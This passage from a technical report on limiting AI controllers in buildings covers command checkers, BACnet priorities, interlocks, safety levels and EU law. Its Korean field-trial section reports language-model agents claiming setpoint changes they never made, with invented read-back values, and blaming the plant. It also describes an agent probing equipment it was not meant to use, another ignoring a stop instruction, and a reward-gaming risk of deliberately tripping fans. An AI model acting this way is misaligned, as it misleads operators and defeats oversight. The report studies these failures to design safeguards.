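This arrangement leaves only one copy of each rule to maintain, but rules written for trained people leave out whatever those people would notice for themselves. In one run, the machine carried out every step of a recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor checks for it. Another recipe passed every check and produced layers whose repeat distance was 20% too long. Nobody has deliberately tried to get round the machine's limits. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, but the paper lists 16 defects, many in that company's own products, which makes it more believable than most suppliers' accounts.

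Industrial programmers have had similar advice for years. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* reproduces one item from a 2021 list of secure coding practices for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial plant. The item recommends checking that values are within range in the controller, even when the operator's screen already restricts them. According to Dale Peterson's *its out top 20 secure plc coding practices* (2021), this check would certainly have prevented the incident at the water works in Oldsmar, Florida, where someone at an operator screen raised the dose of lye to more than 100 times its normal level. Some later accounts blame an employee's mistake rather than an intruder, but a range check guards against both.

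A limit in the device itself is the last defence, and it also applies to commands from a technician's laptop plugged in beside the machine. But a device usually has data only about itself. A chiller's controller can reject a setpoint of 2°C, but it may get no warning that somebody is about to stop the pump the chiller depends on.

| Where the limit sits | Still works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
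| AI controller's own code | The model or optimiser favours an extreme command | The AI software has a bug, or an update changes the limit |
| Separate command checker | The AI controller is faulty, retrained or replaced | Something writes to the BMS by another route |
| BMS | The command comes from any program or operator screen | Someone edits the BMS program or writes directly to the device |
| Device | All the software above it is faulty | The danger depends on other equipment |

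Most buildings should use several of these, with the detailed limits in the command checker and wider ones in the BMS and the devices. The ranges have to nest, with the checker's the narrowest. If a device accepts only 6 to 10°C but the checker accepts 5 to 10°C, a command for 5.5°C will pass the checker and fail at the device.

### Refuse, clip or hold

Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 7°C, the permitted range is 5 to 10°C, and the AI controller sends a command for 4.8°C. A checker can refuse the command, sending nothing to the plant and returning an error. It can also clip the command to 5°C, the nearest permitted value, or hold the setpoint by sending 7°C again. Refusing and holding have the same effect on the plant, but after a hold the AI controller may not receive an error. The checker can also substitute a default value that does no harm to the process, as in the coding practice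 that Instrumentation Tools reproduces.

Clipping works well for limits on how fast a setting can change. The hotel controller's limit is 10 percentage points per cycle, so a request to open a valve from 40% to 100% moves it to 50% now and 60% in the next cycle. Refusing the request would leave the valve at 40% until the AI controller sent a command within the limit.

Clipping works badly when a request is wrong in kind rather than slightly too large. Suppose a software update makes the AI controller send temperatures in Fahrenheit. It requests 44°F, a sensible 6.7°C, but the checker reads this as 44°C and clips it to 10°C, and this repeats every five minutes. The BMS shows a steady, permitted setpoint while the rooms slowly become warm and humid, and no alarm sounds. If the checker refused the command instead, the setpoint would stay at 7°C and the log would show an error within one cycle.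 A broken sensor can also make the AI controller request ever colder water, and clipping would then hold the plant at its coldest permitted setting all night.

Clipping two related commands separately can also cause a new breach. With the heating and cooling ranges that ThermoLLM uses, a request to heat to 24°C and cool to 22°C becomes 23.25°C for both, which breaks the rule that the heating setpoint must be lower than the cooling setpoint. On/off commands have no nearest allowed value to clip to, so a checker can only refuse them or hold the last state.

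A reasonable policy is to clip a command to the limit when the limit is on speed or the excess is small, and to refuse any other command that exceeds a limit. The checker should count the clips and alert an operator after a few in a row. It should also report to the AI controller which command it actually sent. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if a learning controller records a command as carried out when it wasn't, it learns from an action that never happened, and its model of the building gets worse.

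Devices differ in how they treat values outside their range. bac_py, an open-source software library for BACnet, returns an out-of-range error. Johnson Controls' *Analog Output Attributes* instead lists a status called "Output Clipped". Someone has to test each type of device on site, because a checker that looks only for errors will miss an out-of-range command if the device only changes a status.

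BACnet allows a program to write several values in one message, but the device makes the writes in order and stops at the first failure, leaving the earlier ones in place. If a message starts the chiller and then a pump, and the pump's command fails, the chiller is left running without enough water. The checker should therefore check the whole group of commands before sending any of them, and put them in an order that is safe if only some succeed. Pumps should start before the chiller and stop after it.

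### Which command wins on a BACnet network

After a refusal, an older command stays in force. On a BACnet network, that command may have come from another person or program, because the protocol stores commands from several sources at once. Each output or setpoint that accepts ranked commands has a priority array, a list of 16 slots. ASHRAE (2025), an official interpretation of the BACnet standard, quotes the rules. A person or program writes a value to one slot, and the device uses the value in the lowest-numbered slot that isn't empty. Writing Null to a slot empties it, which releases the command. A write that doesn't specify a slot goes to slot 16.

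If all 16 slots are empty, the device uses a stored value called Relinquish_Default, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains. According to Beckhoff, levels 1 and 2 are usually for life safety, 5 for protecting critical equipment, 6 for minimum on and off times, and 8 for a human operator. The site can assign most of the others. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* puts schedules at 15. An AI controller fits between the operator and the schedule, for example at level 12.

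Suppose the schedule sets the chilled water to 7°C, the AI controller lowers it to 6.5°C, and an operator then raises it to 8°C. Relinquish_Default is 9°C. Each of them then releases its command in turn:

| Event | Level 8, operator | Level 12, AI controller | Level 16, schedule | Setpoint in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule writes 7°C | empty | empty | 7°C | 7°C |
| AI controller writes 6.5°C | empty | 6.5°C | 7°C | 6.5°C |
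| Operator writes 8°C | 8°C | 6.5°C | 7°C | 8°C |
| Operator releases | empty | 6.5°C | 7°C | 6.5°C |
| AI controller releases | empty | empty | 7°C | 7°C |
| Schedule releases | empty | empty | empty | 9°C |

The array determines which command takes effect, but it doesn't limit the command's value. If the AI controller had written 2°C at level 12, the setpoint would have fallen to 2°C as soon as the operator released their command, unless a range limit elsewhere prevented it.

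The operator's release also moves the setpoint from 8 to 6.5°C at once. That is three times the largest step that the invented office's envelope allows, and the command checker can't stop it because the AI controller's command had already passed the checks. Having the AI controller release its slot whenever an operator takes over helps a little, but the setpoint would still jump from 8 to 7°C. A ramp in the BMS, applied to the final setpoint regardless of its source, solves the problem.

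If the AI controller crashes just after writing 6.5°C, that value stays in slot 12, and the schedule keeps writing to slot 16 without effect, possibly for weeks. A Schneider Electric support note describes a similar case with a human command. An operator switched a point off, and it stayed off while the building's program was commanding it on, because nobody had released the operator's command. A power cut may not clear every command either, since the Johnson Controls device has a setting that restores operator overrides and default-level commands after a power failure. Removing a crashed controller's command requires a separate watchdog timer, which detects that the controller has stopped and releases its slot.

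Schneider Electric's remedy was to give the operators' workstation the same priority as the program, so that the program could take control again. This would be a poor choice with an AI controller. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that when two sources share a priority level, the most recent command takes effect, and either source can release the other's command. An AI controller that writes every five minutes would overwrite an operator's setting within five minutes.

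Some setpoints have no priority array. BACnet devices ignore the priority of a write to such a point, so the latest write takes effect, whoever sent it. Under the rules that ASHRAE quotes, a device that receives a Null to release a command at one of these points leaves the value unchanged but reports success. A fallback routine could try to release the AI controller's 6.5°C, receive a success message and leave the setpoint at 6.5°C. Engineers should check that every point the AI controller writes to has a priority array before they rely on releases.

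Priorities affect the equipment limits too. If a device enforces the chiller's minimum run time at level 6, an operator's stop command at level 8 will not override it. The invented office's low-flow stop must therefore be at level 5 or a lower number, so that it can stop the chiller before the minimum run time ends.

### A command checker, step by step

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) describe a compact command checker that they built for language-model agents at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Every agent command goes through it, and its code is the same in every run. Its order of checks would suit most buildings.

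The checker starts with the list of points that the AI controller may write to, and refuses commands to any other point. If the list is missing or won't load, the checker should refuse every command. The list also has to match the real wiring. On the deposition machine, Penkov discovered that the configuration had the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. Earlier test recipes matched the labels, so no check could detect that they were wrong for the machine. Someone should therefore command each listed point once and watch which equipment moves.

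The checker then confirms that the value is a number, in the right unit, and between the minimum and the maximum. Some ranges depend on what the plant is doing, and MITRE's *Operational Logic Validation* recommends checking a value against the current operating state as well as the general range. In the worked example, for instance, the maximum outdoor airflow applies only when it is below 5°C outside.

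The checker then looks for recent human activity. A technician who has just changed a setpoint probably has a reason, and may have a hand inside the equipment. BACnet defines two records that help (ASHRAE, 2020). Last_Command_Time gives the time of the latest change from any source, so the AI controller's own commands also update it. Command_Time_Array keeps a separate time for each priority level, and its eighth entry gives the time of the latest write at the operator's level. If a device has neither record, the checker can compare the current value with the last one it wrote and treat an unexplained difference as a change made by a person.

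The checker then applies the limits on change, which cover the size of one step, the total over an hour and the cumulative total. It measures each step from the value now in force. Last, it checks whether enough time has passed since the previous change, which matters most in plants that respond slowly. In Joo and Kim's test chamber, the air temperature had a time constant of about three hours, meaning that it took that long to make about two-thirds of its eventual change. A controller that detects little change after ten minutes and commands a further change will overshoot hours later.

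The following example applies these checks to a series of chilled-water commands in the hypothetical office. The setpoint may range from 5 to 10°C and move by up to 0.5°C in five minutes and 2°C in an hour. The checker also requires five minutes between changes and refuses all commands for an hour after a person intervenes. The setpoint has been at 8°C all morning.

| Time | Setpoint in force | AI controller asks for | Result |
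|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 8.0°C | 7.5°C | Accepted |
| 13:02 | 7.5°C | 7.0°C | Refused: only two minutes since the last change |
| 13:05 | 7.5°C | 7.0°C | Accepted |
| 13:10 | 7.0°C | 44 | Refused: out of range, probably Fahrenheit |
| 13:15 | 7.0°C | 6.0°C | Refused: step of 1°C |
| 13:20 | 7.0°C | 6.5°C | Accepted |
| 13:25 | 6.5°C | 6.0°C | Accepted |
| 13:30 | 6.0°C | 5.5°C | Refused: 2.5°C below the highest setpoint of the past hour |
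| 13:45 | 8.0°C, set by an operator at 13:40 | 7.5°C | Refused: recent human activity |

Once a command passes, the checker writes it at the AI controller's own priority level. The device may still reject it. Chipkin's *BACnet WriteProperty Service* lists the possible errors, and the most common one means the point is read-only on that device.

A successful write doesn't prove that anything changed. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure in an Educational Building* (2026), researchers wrote a value to a lighting object at level 8, and their tool displayed "Property was updated". A command at level 2, which overrides level 8, was already active, so the new value might have had no effect on the lights. The deposition machine had a worse version of this problem. It accepted a wrongly formatted command to a power supply, discarded it and logged nothing,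 while the sender treated the supply as on.

After writing to a point, the checker should read back the value in force, the active priority level and its own slot. The value alone isn't enough, because another source may have written the same one. The reading also has to be fresh. In one failed run on the deposition machine, the power supplies were delivering 0 volts, but the agent couldn't tell because it was receiving old readings.

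If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the checker can't determine whether the device carried out the command. Penkov and colleagues' software never resends a command in that situation, because repeating it might toggle a valve twice, for example. It leaves the agent to check the machine's state first. Building commands are safer to repeat if they give a final value, such as "set to 6.5°C", instead of a change, such as "lower by 0.5°C".

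Finally, the checker logs every command, including those it refuses. A useful entry includes the requested value, the value sent, the reading afterwards, the time and the reason for any refusal. If the log left out refused commands, a controller that constantly requested values outside its limits would appear to stay within them.

### Fourteen live runs in Korea

Joo and Kim tested their checker on a working air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber, the kind that factories use for dry rooms. Several research groups use the plant every day. In most runs the agent was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and in some it was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

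In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber from below −24°C to between −24 and −21°C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, give or take 0.3°C. The checker let the agent change only one setpoint per run, either the air handler's humidity setpoint (between 3 and 7%) or the supply-air temperature (between 15 and 21°C). Joo and Kim told the agent the goal, but it had to learn from the checker's refusals which setpoint it could use and what the limits were.

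The agents sent 61 commands to the checker, which refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in that run | 11 |
| Desiccant-rotor setpoint, not allowed in that run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in that run | 1 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

Two more commands named a setpoint that the plant doesn't make writable, and the software rejected them before they reached the checker. Every setpoint change during the runs went through the checker.

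Much of the 41% refusal rate follows from the design of the test, because an agent that doesn't know which setpoint it may use has to guess. Most of the guesses were sensible, since the agents' information about the plant included a recommendation to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air. Nothing suggests that the refused commands would have damaged the plant. But they show that an agent that knows a plant well will try to use any equipment that seems relevant to its goal, including equipment that nobody meant it to use.

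The nine refusals for cumulative change point to a conflict between the limit and the task that a short calculation would have predicted. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2°C for each degree of increase in supply-air temperature, so the cumulative limit of 3°C allowed at most 0.45 to 0.6°C of warming, and the task required 0.6°C. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its allowance.

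The checker never refused a command for being out of range or too soon after the last one, and no person wrote to the plant during any run. The trial therefore does not show how well the check for human activity works, although that check would matter a great deal in an occupied building.

The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded in about an hour. Both failed runs began on weekdays with the chamber still warm from other people's experiments. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours, and the other run stopped after 41 minutes, so it is unclear whether the target was achievable. The results are encouraging for agents working within tight limits, but there were few runs, all on one plant, and no conventional controller was tested on the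 same tasks.

The agents' accounts were much less reliable than their control. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. During one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with invented read-back values. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved and blamed the plant. Depending on the run, 24 to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the information it had just received. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings from the plant in every turn, the figure was 4 to 19%.

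An operator who relied on the agent's messages would have thought the plant was ignoring the agent's commands, and might have called a technician to look for a fault. The checker's log showed there had been no commands. Joo and Kim therefore recommend treating the log as the record of what happened. The log has to come from the checker's own code rather than from anything the agent writes.

### Why a prompt is not enough

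The Korean runs don't directly test whether writing the limits into a language model's instructions could replace the checker, because the agents weren't given their limits. Giving them the limits would probably have prevented most of the 15 commands to the wrong setpoint.

But a model can read an instruction and not follow it. When the deposition machine rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent kept checking for remote mode, although its instructions were to stop. This did no harm, and the agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5.1 in the later runs, followed most of its other instructions and produced good mirrors. But even rare lapses add up in a building. An AI controller that sets one temperature every five minutes sends 288 commands a day. If it ignored a limit once in a thousand commands, it would breach that limit about twice a week.

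Instructions can also be wrong, as on the deposition machine, where a mistaken instruction left a valve nearly closed at the end of a run. A limit in the checker can be wrong too, but an engineer can test it by sending a forbidden value and seeing whether the checker rejects it. The checker will then treat that value the same way every time until someone changes the code or the settings. An engineer learns much less when a prompt passes the same test once, because the model may respond differently to the same value on another day, when the other sensor readings are different.

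The limits should still go in the prompt, so that the agent can plan within them and doesn't waste turns on commands the checker will refuse. Each refusal should also include its reason. In one of the Korean dew-point runs, the agent first tried the desiccant rotor, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity setpoint instead, which brought the air to its target.

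## Interlocks that work without the AI

An interlock stops equipment or forces it into a fixed position when a temperature, pressure or gas reading crosses a threshold, whatever the AI controller, the BMS or an operator has commanded. It therefore covers cases that a command checker cannot. The checker can only stop commands that pass through it, so it does nothing when a heating valve jams shut on a cold night, or when a command within every limit has an effect that nobody foresaw.

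ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* gives a simple example of an interlock on a heat exchanger that uses steam to heat a building's water. A flow switch closes the steam valve whenever the water pump isn't running, and the valve stays shut even if the AI controller commands it to open.

An interlock usually shuts down a whole machine, while a checker can block one command and leave the plant running. Engineers therefore set the interlock's threshold outside the operating envelope, so that the interlock rarely trips while the other limits hold.

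Some interlocks are software. The low-flow stop in the invented office, for example, could be a rule in the BMS that overrides the AI controller's commands. That rule would still work if the AI failed, but not if the BMS failed. A hardwired interlock is a switch in the equipment's own electrical circuit, so it doesn't depend on the AI or the BMS.

### Four interlocks, from sensor to action

The interlock that protects a coil from freezing is a freezestat, a switch whose sensor is a long, thin tube. An installer zigzags the tube across the face of the coil. HPAC Engineering's *Freezestat Control Methods Protect Coils* explains that this is done because nobody can predict where the coldest spot will be. Under *MIL-HDBK-1003/3*, a US military design handbook, the freezestat trips if any point along the tube falls below the setpoint. ACHR News' *The Freeze Stat* gives a typical setpoint of 38°F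 (about 3°C), slightly above the freezing point of water.

A freezestat trip stops the supply fan, sends the dampers and valves to their fail-safe positions and raises an alarm. Instrumentation Tools' *Freeze Protection Thermostat Logic*, a specification posted to a forum, has the freezestat cut power to the damper and valve motors. Springs then close the outdoor-air damper, open the return-air damper, and fully open the hot-water and chilled-water valves. Opening the chilled-water valve helps because moving water freezes more slowly, but the water in the coil stays still if the AI controller has switched off the chilled-water pumps to save energy. If the coil has no antifreeze, the trip should also start a pump.

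Both the handbook and *TI 810-11* (1998), a set of US Army design criteria, require the freezestat to have a manual reset. Having to reset it gives someone a reason to look at the coil before cold air blows across it again. Manufacturers also sell freezestats that reset automatically.

High-pressure cutouts protect both ducts and chillers. A fan that runs against nearly closed dampers can split the duct, so a pressure switch just after the fan stops it before the pressure exceeds what the duct can withstand. In a chiller, a similar switch on the refrigerant pipe leaving the compressor stops the compressor when the pressure rises too high because the chiller can't get rid of its heat. An AI controller could cause this by combining two permitted commands, a low flow of condenser water and a warm cooling-tower setpoint. Both kinds of switch usually need a manual reset, since a trip normally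 means something is broken or badly set. The chiller also has a relief valve, which opens mechanically and releases refrigerant if the pressure keeps rising.

Fire interlocks keep fans from spreading smoke. Under *TI 810-11*, a smoke detector in either the supply or the return duct stops the supply fan and raises an alarm, and the fan can't restart until someone resets the detector. Larger buildings may have a smoke-control system, in which the fire alarm panel stops some fans and forces others on, for instance to extract smoke or to keep it out of a stairwell. The AI controller should have no write access to the points this system uses. Even without that access, it may respond to the stopped fans and rising room temperatures by requesting more air. Those requests have no effect during the alarm, but the last one may still be in force when somebody resets the panel.

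A refrigerant leak calls for more ventilation. Most common refrigerants are heavier than air and can displace the oxygen in a plant room, so the detector sits near the floor. A typical system starts the extract fan and an alarm at a low concentration, then runs the fan at full speed and sounds an evacuation alarm at a higher one. The first alarm often clears itself, but the evacuation alarm needs a manual reset. Any boiler in the room should also stop, because a flame can break refrigerant down into corrosive, toxic gases.

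Many newer air conditioners use mildly flammable refrigerants. If the refrigerant leaks, a detector may stop the compressor and run the indoor fan to dilute the gas. A freezestat or smoke detector on the same air handler would stop that fan. Designers normally give the fire alarm priority, but someone has to write down which interlock takes priority in every pair that can conflict, and then check that the wiring matches.

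### What independence requires

An interlock is independent of the AI controller and the checker if no single fault can disable them together. An engineer can judge this by separately examining the sensor, the logic, the power supply and the final device, which physically stops the fan or moves the damper.

| Part | Independent freeze protection | Freeze protection that shares a weakness |
|---|---|---|
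| Sensor | The freezestat has its own tube | A BMS rule reads the same duct sensor as the checker |
| Logic | The switch opens the fan's control circuit directly | A controller has to be running for the rule to work |
| Power | Losing power stops the fan, and springs move the dampers | The stop signal needs power from the BMS panel |
| Final device | A separate contactor cuts power to the fan motor | A network message asks the fan's speed drive to stop |

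*TI 810-11* keeps the freezestat's trip independent of the control panel, which monitors the freezestat through an extra set of contacts so that it can raise an alarm. The manual switch beside a fan, which usually has settings for hand, off and automatic, also needs checking. In some wiring the freezestat works only in automatic, so a technician who leaves the switch on hand unknowingly removes the protection. The forum specification prevents this by requiring the fans to stop when the freezestat trips, whatever the switch position.

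Interlocks are rarely fully separate from the BMS. The freezestat's spring and the BMS usually move the same outdoor-air damper, and if the damper's shaft has seized open, neither can close it. An interlock that also stops the fan can still keep most of the cold air off the coil.

### What a shared sensor costs

Suppose that an AI controller sends two commands a year that would freeze a coil. The checker misses 1 in 10 of them, and the freeze cutout fails 1 time in 100. If these failures have nothing to do with each other, the expected number of frozen coils is

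2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year

or one in 500 years. Now suppose that the cutout is a BMS rule that reads the same temperature sensor as the checker. In 1 of every 20 cases that the checker misses, the cause is that this sensor reads too high, and then the cutout can't detect the cold either. In the other 19 cases, the cutout still works 99 times out of 100. The rate becomes

2 × 0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0119 a year

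or about one in 84 years, which is six times as often. Either figure might be acceptable for a single coil. But an owner with 100 such coils would expect to lose one every five years with separate sensors, and slightly more than one a year with shared ones.

A more reliable cutout would hardly help. If it failed only 1 time in 1,000, the rate would fall from 0.0119 to 0.0102, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the sensor. Giving the original cutout its own sensor would bring the rate back to about 0.002.

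These numbers are invented, and a real building would seldom have enough failures to estimate the 1 in 20. But the owner doesn't need the exact figure. Tracing the interlocks' wires on the drawings, and then in the plant room, will show what each one shares with the checker.

### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective systems of this kind. Its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems* explains two of its terms. The safety function is what a protective system does, such as stopping a fan when a coil gets too cold, and the safety integrity level (SIL) is how well it does it. The standard has four levels:

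| Level | Chance of failing when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

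Low demand means the system has to act no more than once a year. The cutout in the example qualifies because only 0.2 dangerous commands a year get past the checker. If the AI controller drove the coil to the trip point every week, the cutout would belong in the high-demand column, and an assessment that assumed low demand would no longer apply.

The low-demand figure is an average over time, and, as *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) notes, it takes credit for tests that reveal hidden failures. For a single simple device, it is roughly

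average chance of failure = λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and T is the time between tests. A cutout with one hidden failure every 50 years (λ = 0.02 a year) and a yearly trip test has an average of 0.01, the figure in the example. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average rises to about 0.1, and the cutout is no better than the checker.

That formula covers only parts that wear out at random. IEC (2022) distinguishes these random failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes such as a wrong specification, a software error or poor maintenance. A freezestat with its tube in a spot that the cold air never reaches will fail every time, however reliable its switch is. According to IEC, systematic failures are the main reason that SILs exist, so the standard covers how people specify, build, check and change a system as well as how often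 its parts break. A cheap freezestat therefore doesn't have a SIL just because it fails only 1 time in 100.

Few of the protective devices in an ordinary air handler have a safety integrity level (SIL) rating. Smoke detectors and fire alarm panels are generally built to fire-safety standards instead, and freezestats and duct pressure switches are usually simple electrical products. SILs or comparable requirements are more common for burner controls on large boilers, electronic safety circuits in lifts, some fixed gas detectors, and the safe-stop input on many variable-speed drives. The safe-stop input lets a hardwired interlock stop a fan without relying on the network commands that the AI controller uses. For most buildings, giving each freezestat its own sensor and testing it would make more sense than paying for a SIL rating on every one.

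ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI that forms part of a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The protections described so far in this section are of the second kind, which is much easier to justify because an engineer can test a switch without having to predict what a neural network will do. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies also advised against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control.

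The 2024 document is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440, which will cover requirements, guidance and examples in that order. Comments on the draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Until the series is finished, suppliers will have little settled guidance on putting AI inside a safety function, and building owners should be sceptical of proposals to do so.

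### Where interlocks fall short

Interlocks sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. A freezestat can respond to a thin stream of cold air that would not have frozen the coil, and an AI controller may cause more of these trips by bringing in more cool outdoor air to avoid running the chiller. ASHRAE's handbook advises checking that the flow switch on a heat exchanger works as expected at minimum flow. An AI controller that slows the pump to save energy may reduce the flow below what the switch can detect, and the interlock will then shut off the heat while water is still moving. After a few such trips at night, a technician may bypass the switch.

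A controller can also trip the same interlock repeatedly. Suppose a freezestat resets itself after ten minutes and the AI controller's last command, to open the outdoor-air damper fully, is still in force. The fan restarts, the coil cools, and ten minutes later the freezestat trips again. At three cycles an hour, the fan motor starts 72 times a day, and the coil stays close to freezing all night. A manual reset prevents this, but it leaves the rooms without ventilation until somebody arrives. For less dangerous trips, a reasonable compromise is to allow one automatic restart and then lock the machine off.

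Whichever kind of reset a building uses, the BMS should set its own commands to match the shutdown, as the forum specification requires, and release the AI controller's commands to the machine that shut down. Otherwise, resetting the switch also restarts whatever caused the trip.

If its reward counts only energy, a reinforcement-learning controller could also learn to cause more fan trips, because a tripped fan uses almost no electricity and so earns a high reward. None of the field trials described so far reported this, but engineers can easily prevent it by giving every trip a large penalty, or by leaving the hours after a trip out of the training data and the savings figures.

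Stopping equipment isn't always safe. An office air handler can stay off for an hour with little harm, but if an interlock shuts off the cooling in a server room, the servers could overheat within minutes. The design therefore needs a second cooling unit that starts when the first one stops.

Several harms that an AI controller can cause usually have no interlock. Most buildings have nothing that forces the outdoor-air damper open when a full meeting room gets stuffy, and no switch that trips when a hot-water tank has been lukewarm for a week or a chiller has started too often in a month. Some of these gaps are hard to fill mechanically. A metal stop that keeps the outdoor-air damper at least 15% open would guarantee some fresh air while the fan runs, but it would also keep the damper from closing after a freeze trip. The building depends on the command checker, the BMS and people reading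 the trends to guard against stale air, *Legionella*, wear and discomfort. The software limits on these harms therefore deserve more careful testing than limits backed by a hardwired switch.

### When EU law treats the AI as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Whether an AI controller in a building counts as high-risk depends largely on what could happen if it fails. It can qualify as part of a regulated product or critical infrastructure.

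Under the product route, the AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, such as those covering lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

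According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that plans heating schedules around a household's habits is not a safety component if the worst outcome of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill. Software that optimises combustion in a gas appliance also aims to save energy, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The same rules apply whether the supplier builds the AI into the product or sells it separately as an add-on or remote service.

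This gives interlocks a legal role as well as a practical one. If a conventional flame safeguard shuts off the gas whatever the AI commands, the supplier has a good argument that an AI failure doesn't endanger anyone. The argument is weaker if the safeguard relies on the AI's own sensor. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding. They are also still a draft and predate the July amendment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

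The amendment also leaves unclear whether optimisation software that endangers only property is covered. The definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but the exception that brings optimisation software back in refers only to "health and safety". An optimiser that could burst a coil and flood an empty office might therefore meet the definition but still be excluded by the later rule. A supplier in this position should get legal advice.

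Most AI controllers that choose setpoints for a whole building probably fall outside the product route, because a building is not one of the listed products. A controller inside a boiler or a lift is more likely to fall within it. The July amendment moved machinery, which can include chillers and air handlers, to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments. But a chiller may also count as pressure equipment, which stays under the original arrangement.

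Under the draft guidelines, AI used in infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets several conditions, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out. The AI must be a safety component in running a utility (electricity, gas, heating or water), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, and it must protect that infrastructure directly. A government must also have designated the operator as a critical entity. The European Commission's examples class a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not a tool that forecasts demand on an electricity grid, because separate systems handle the core safety functions. By that reasoning, an AI controller that only reduces the cost of cooling a data centre would probably not be high-risk either, provided that independent equipment protects the people and machines inside.

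The amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for the product route. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and this also covers new units of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a controller in a town hall or a state school, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An owner who buys a high-risk controller in 2027 and expects to replace its AI model two years later should agree in the contract who will pay for compliance if the replacement ends the exemption.

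Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), European standards bodies had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems by October 2026 and were still developing the others.

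## Predicting whether a command will breach a limit later

A predictive filter is software that forecasts a command's effect on the building and changes or blocks the command if the forecast breaks a state limit. It can catch a permitted command that would leave a room too cold two hours later. An interlock cannot do this because it acts only when a reading crosses its threshold, and a command checker cannot because it does not forecast a command's effects.

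### Why state limits need a forecast

Suppose a room is at 18.3°C on a night when it is −10°C outside, and the state limit is a floor of 18°C. Every 15 minutes, the AI controller chooses a heating output u between 0 (off) and 1 (full). A simple model of the room is

T(next) = T − (Δt / τ) × (T − T_out) + b × u

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, Δt is the step of 0.25 hours, and b is the warming that full heat adds in one step. The time constant τ is 20 hours, so in each step the room loses 0.25/20, or 1.25%, of its temperature difference from the outdoors. With the heating off, it falls to

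18.3 − 0.0125 × 28.3 = 17.946°C

or about 17.95°C, just below the floor. "Off" is an ordinary command and the current reading is fine, so only the forecast reveals the problem.

Real rooms are harder to forecast because walls and floors store heat. Two rooms with air at 18.3°C can cool at different rates if one has colder walls, and very few buildings measure wall temperature. *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) partly gets round this by giving its learning controller the previous six temperature readings as well as the current one. The earlier readings help because a room that has been cooling quickly probably has cold walls.

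### Discarding risky candidates

One way to use a forecast is to generate many possible commands and throw out those that might break a limit. Luo and colleagues did this in their 2022 trial. For each candidate command and each of the 24 state limits, ten neural networks predicted the highest reading over the next 15 minutes (or the lowest, if the limit was a minimum). For a maximum, the software kept the candidate only if

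μ + α × σ ≤ limit, with α = 1

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree. For a minimum, the cautious estimate is μ − σ.

The plant limits supply water to a maximum of 45°F. If the networks predict an average of 44.6°F for a candidate command, with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the sum is 44.9°F and the software keeps the candidate. The software discards another candidate with a lower average of 44.4°F because its standard deviation of 0.8°F brings the sum to 45.2°F. The rule therefore steers the controller away from commands with few similar examples in the networks' training data.

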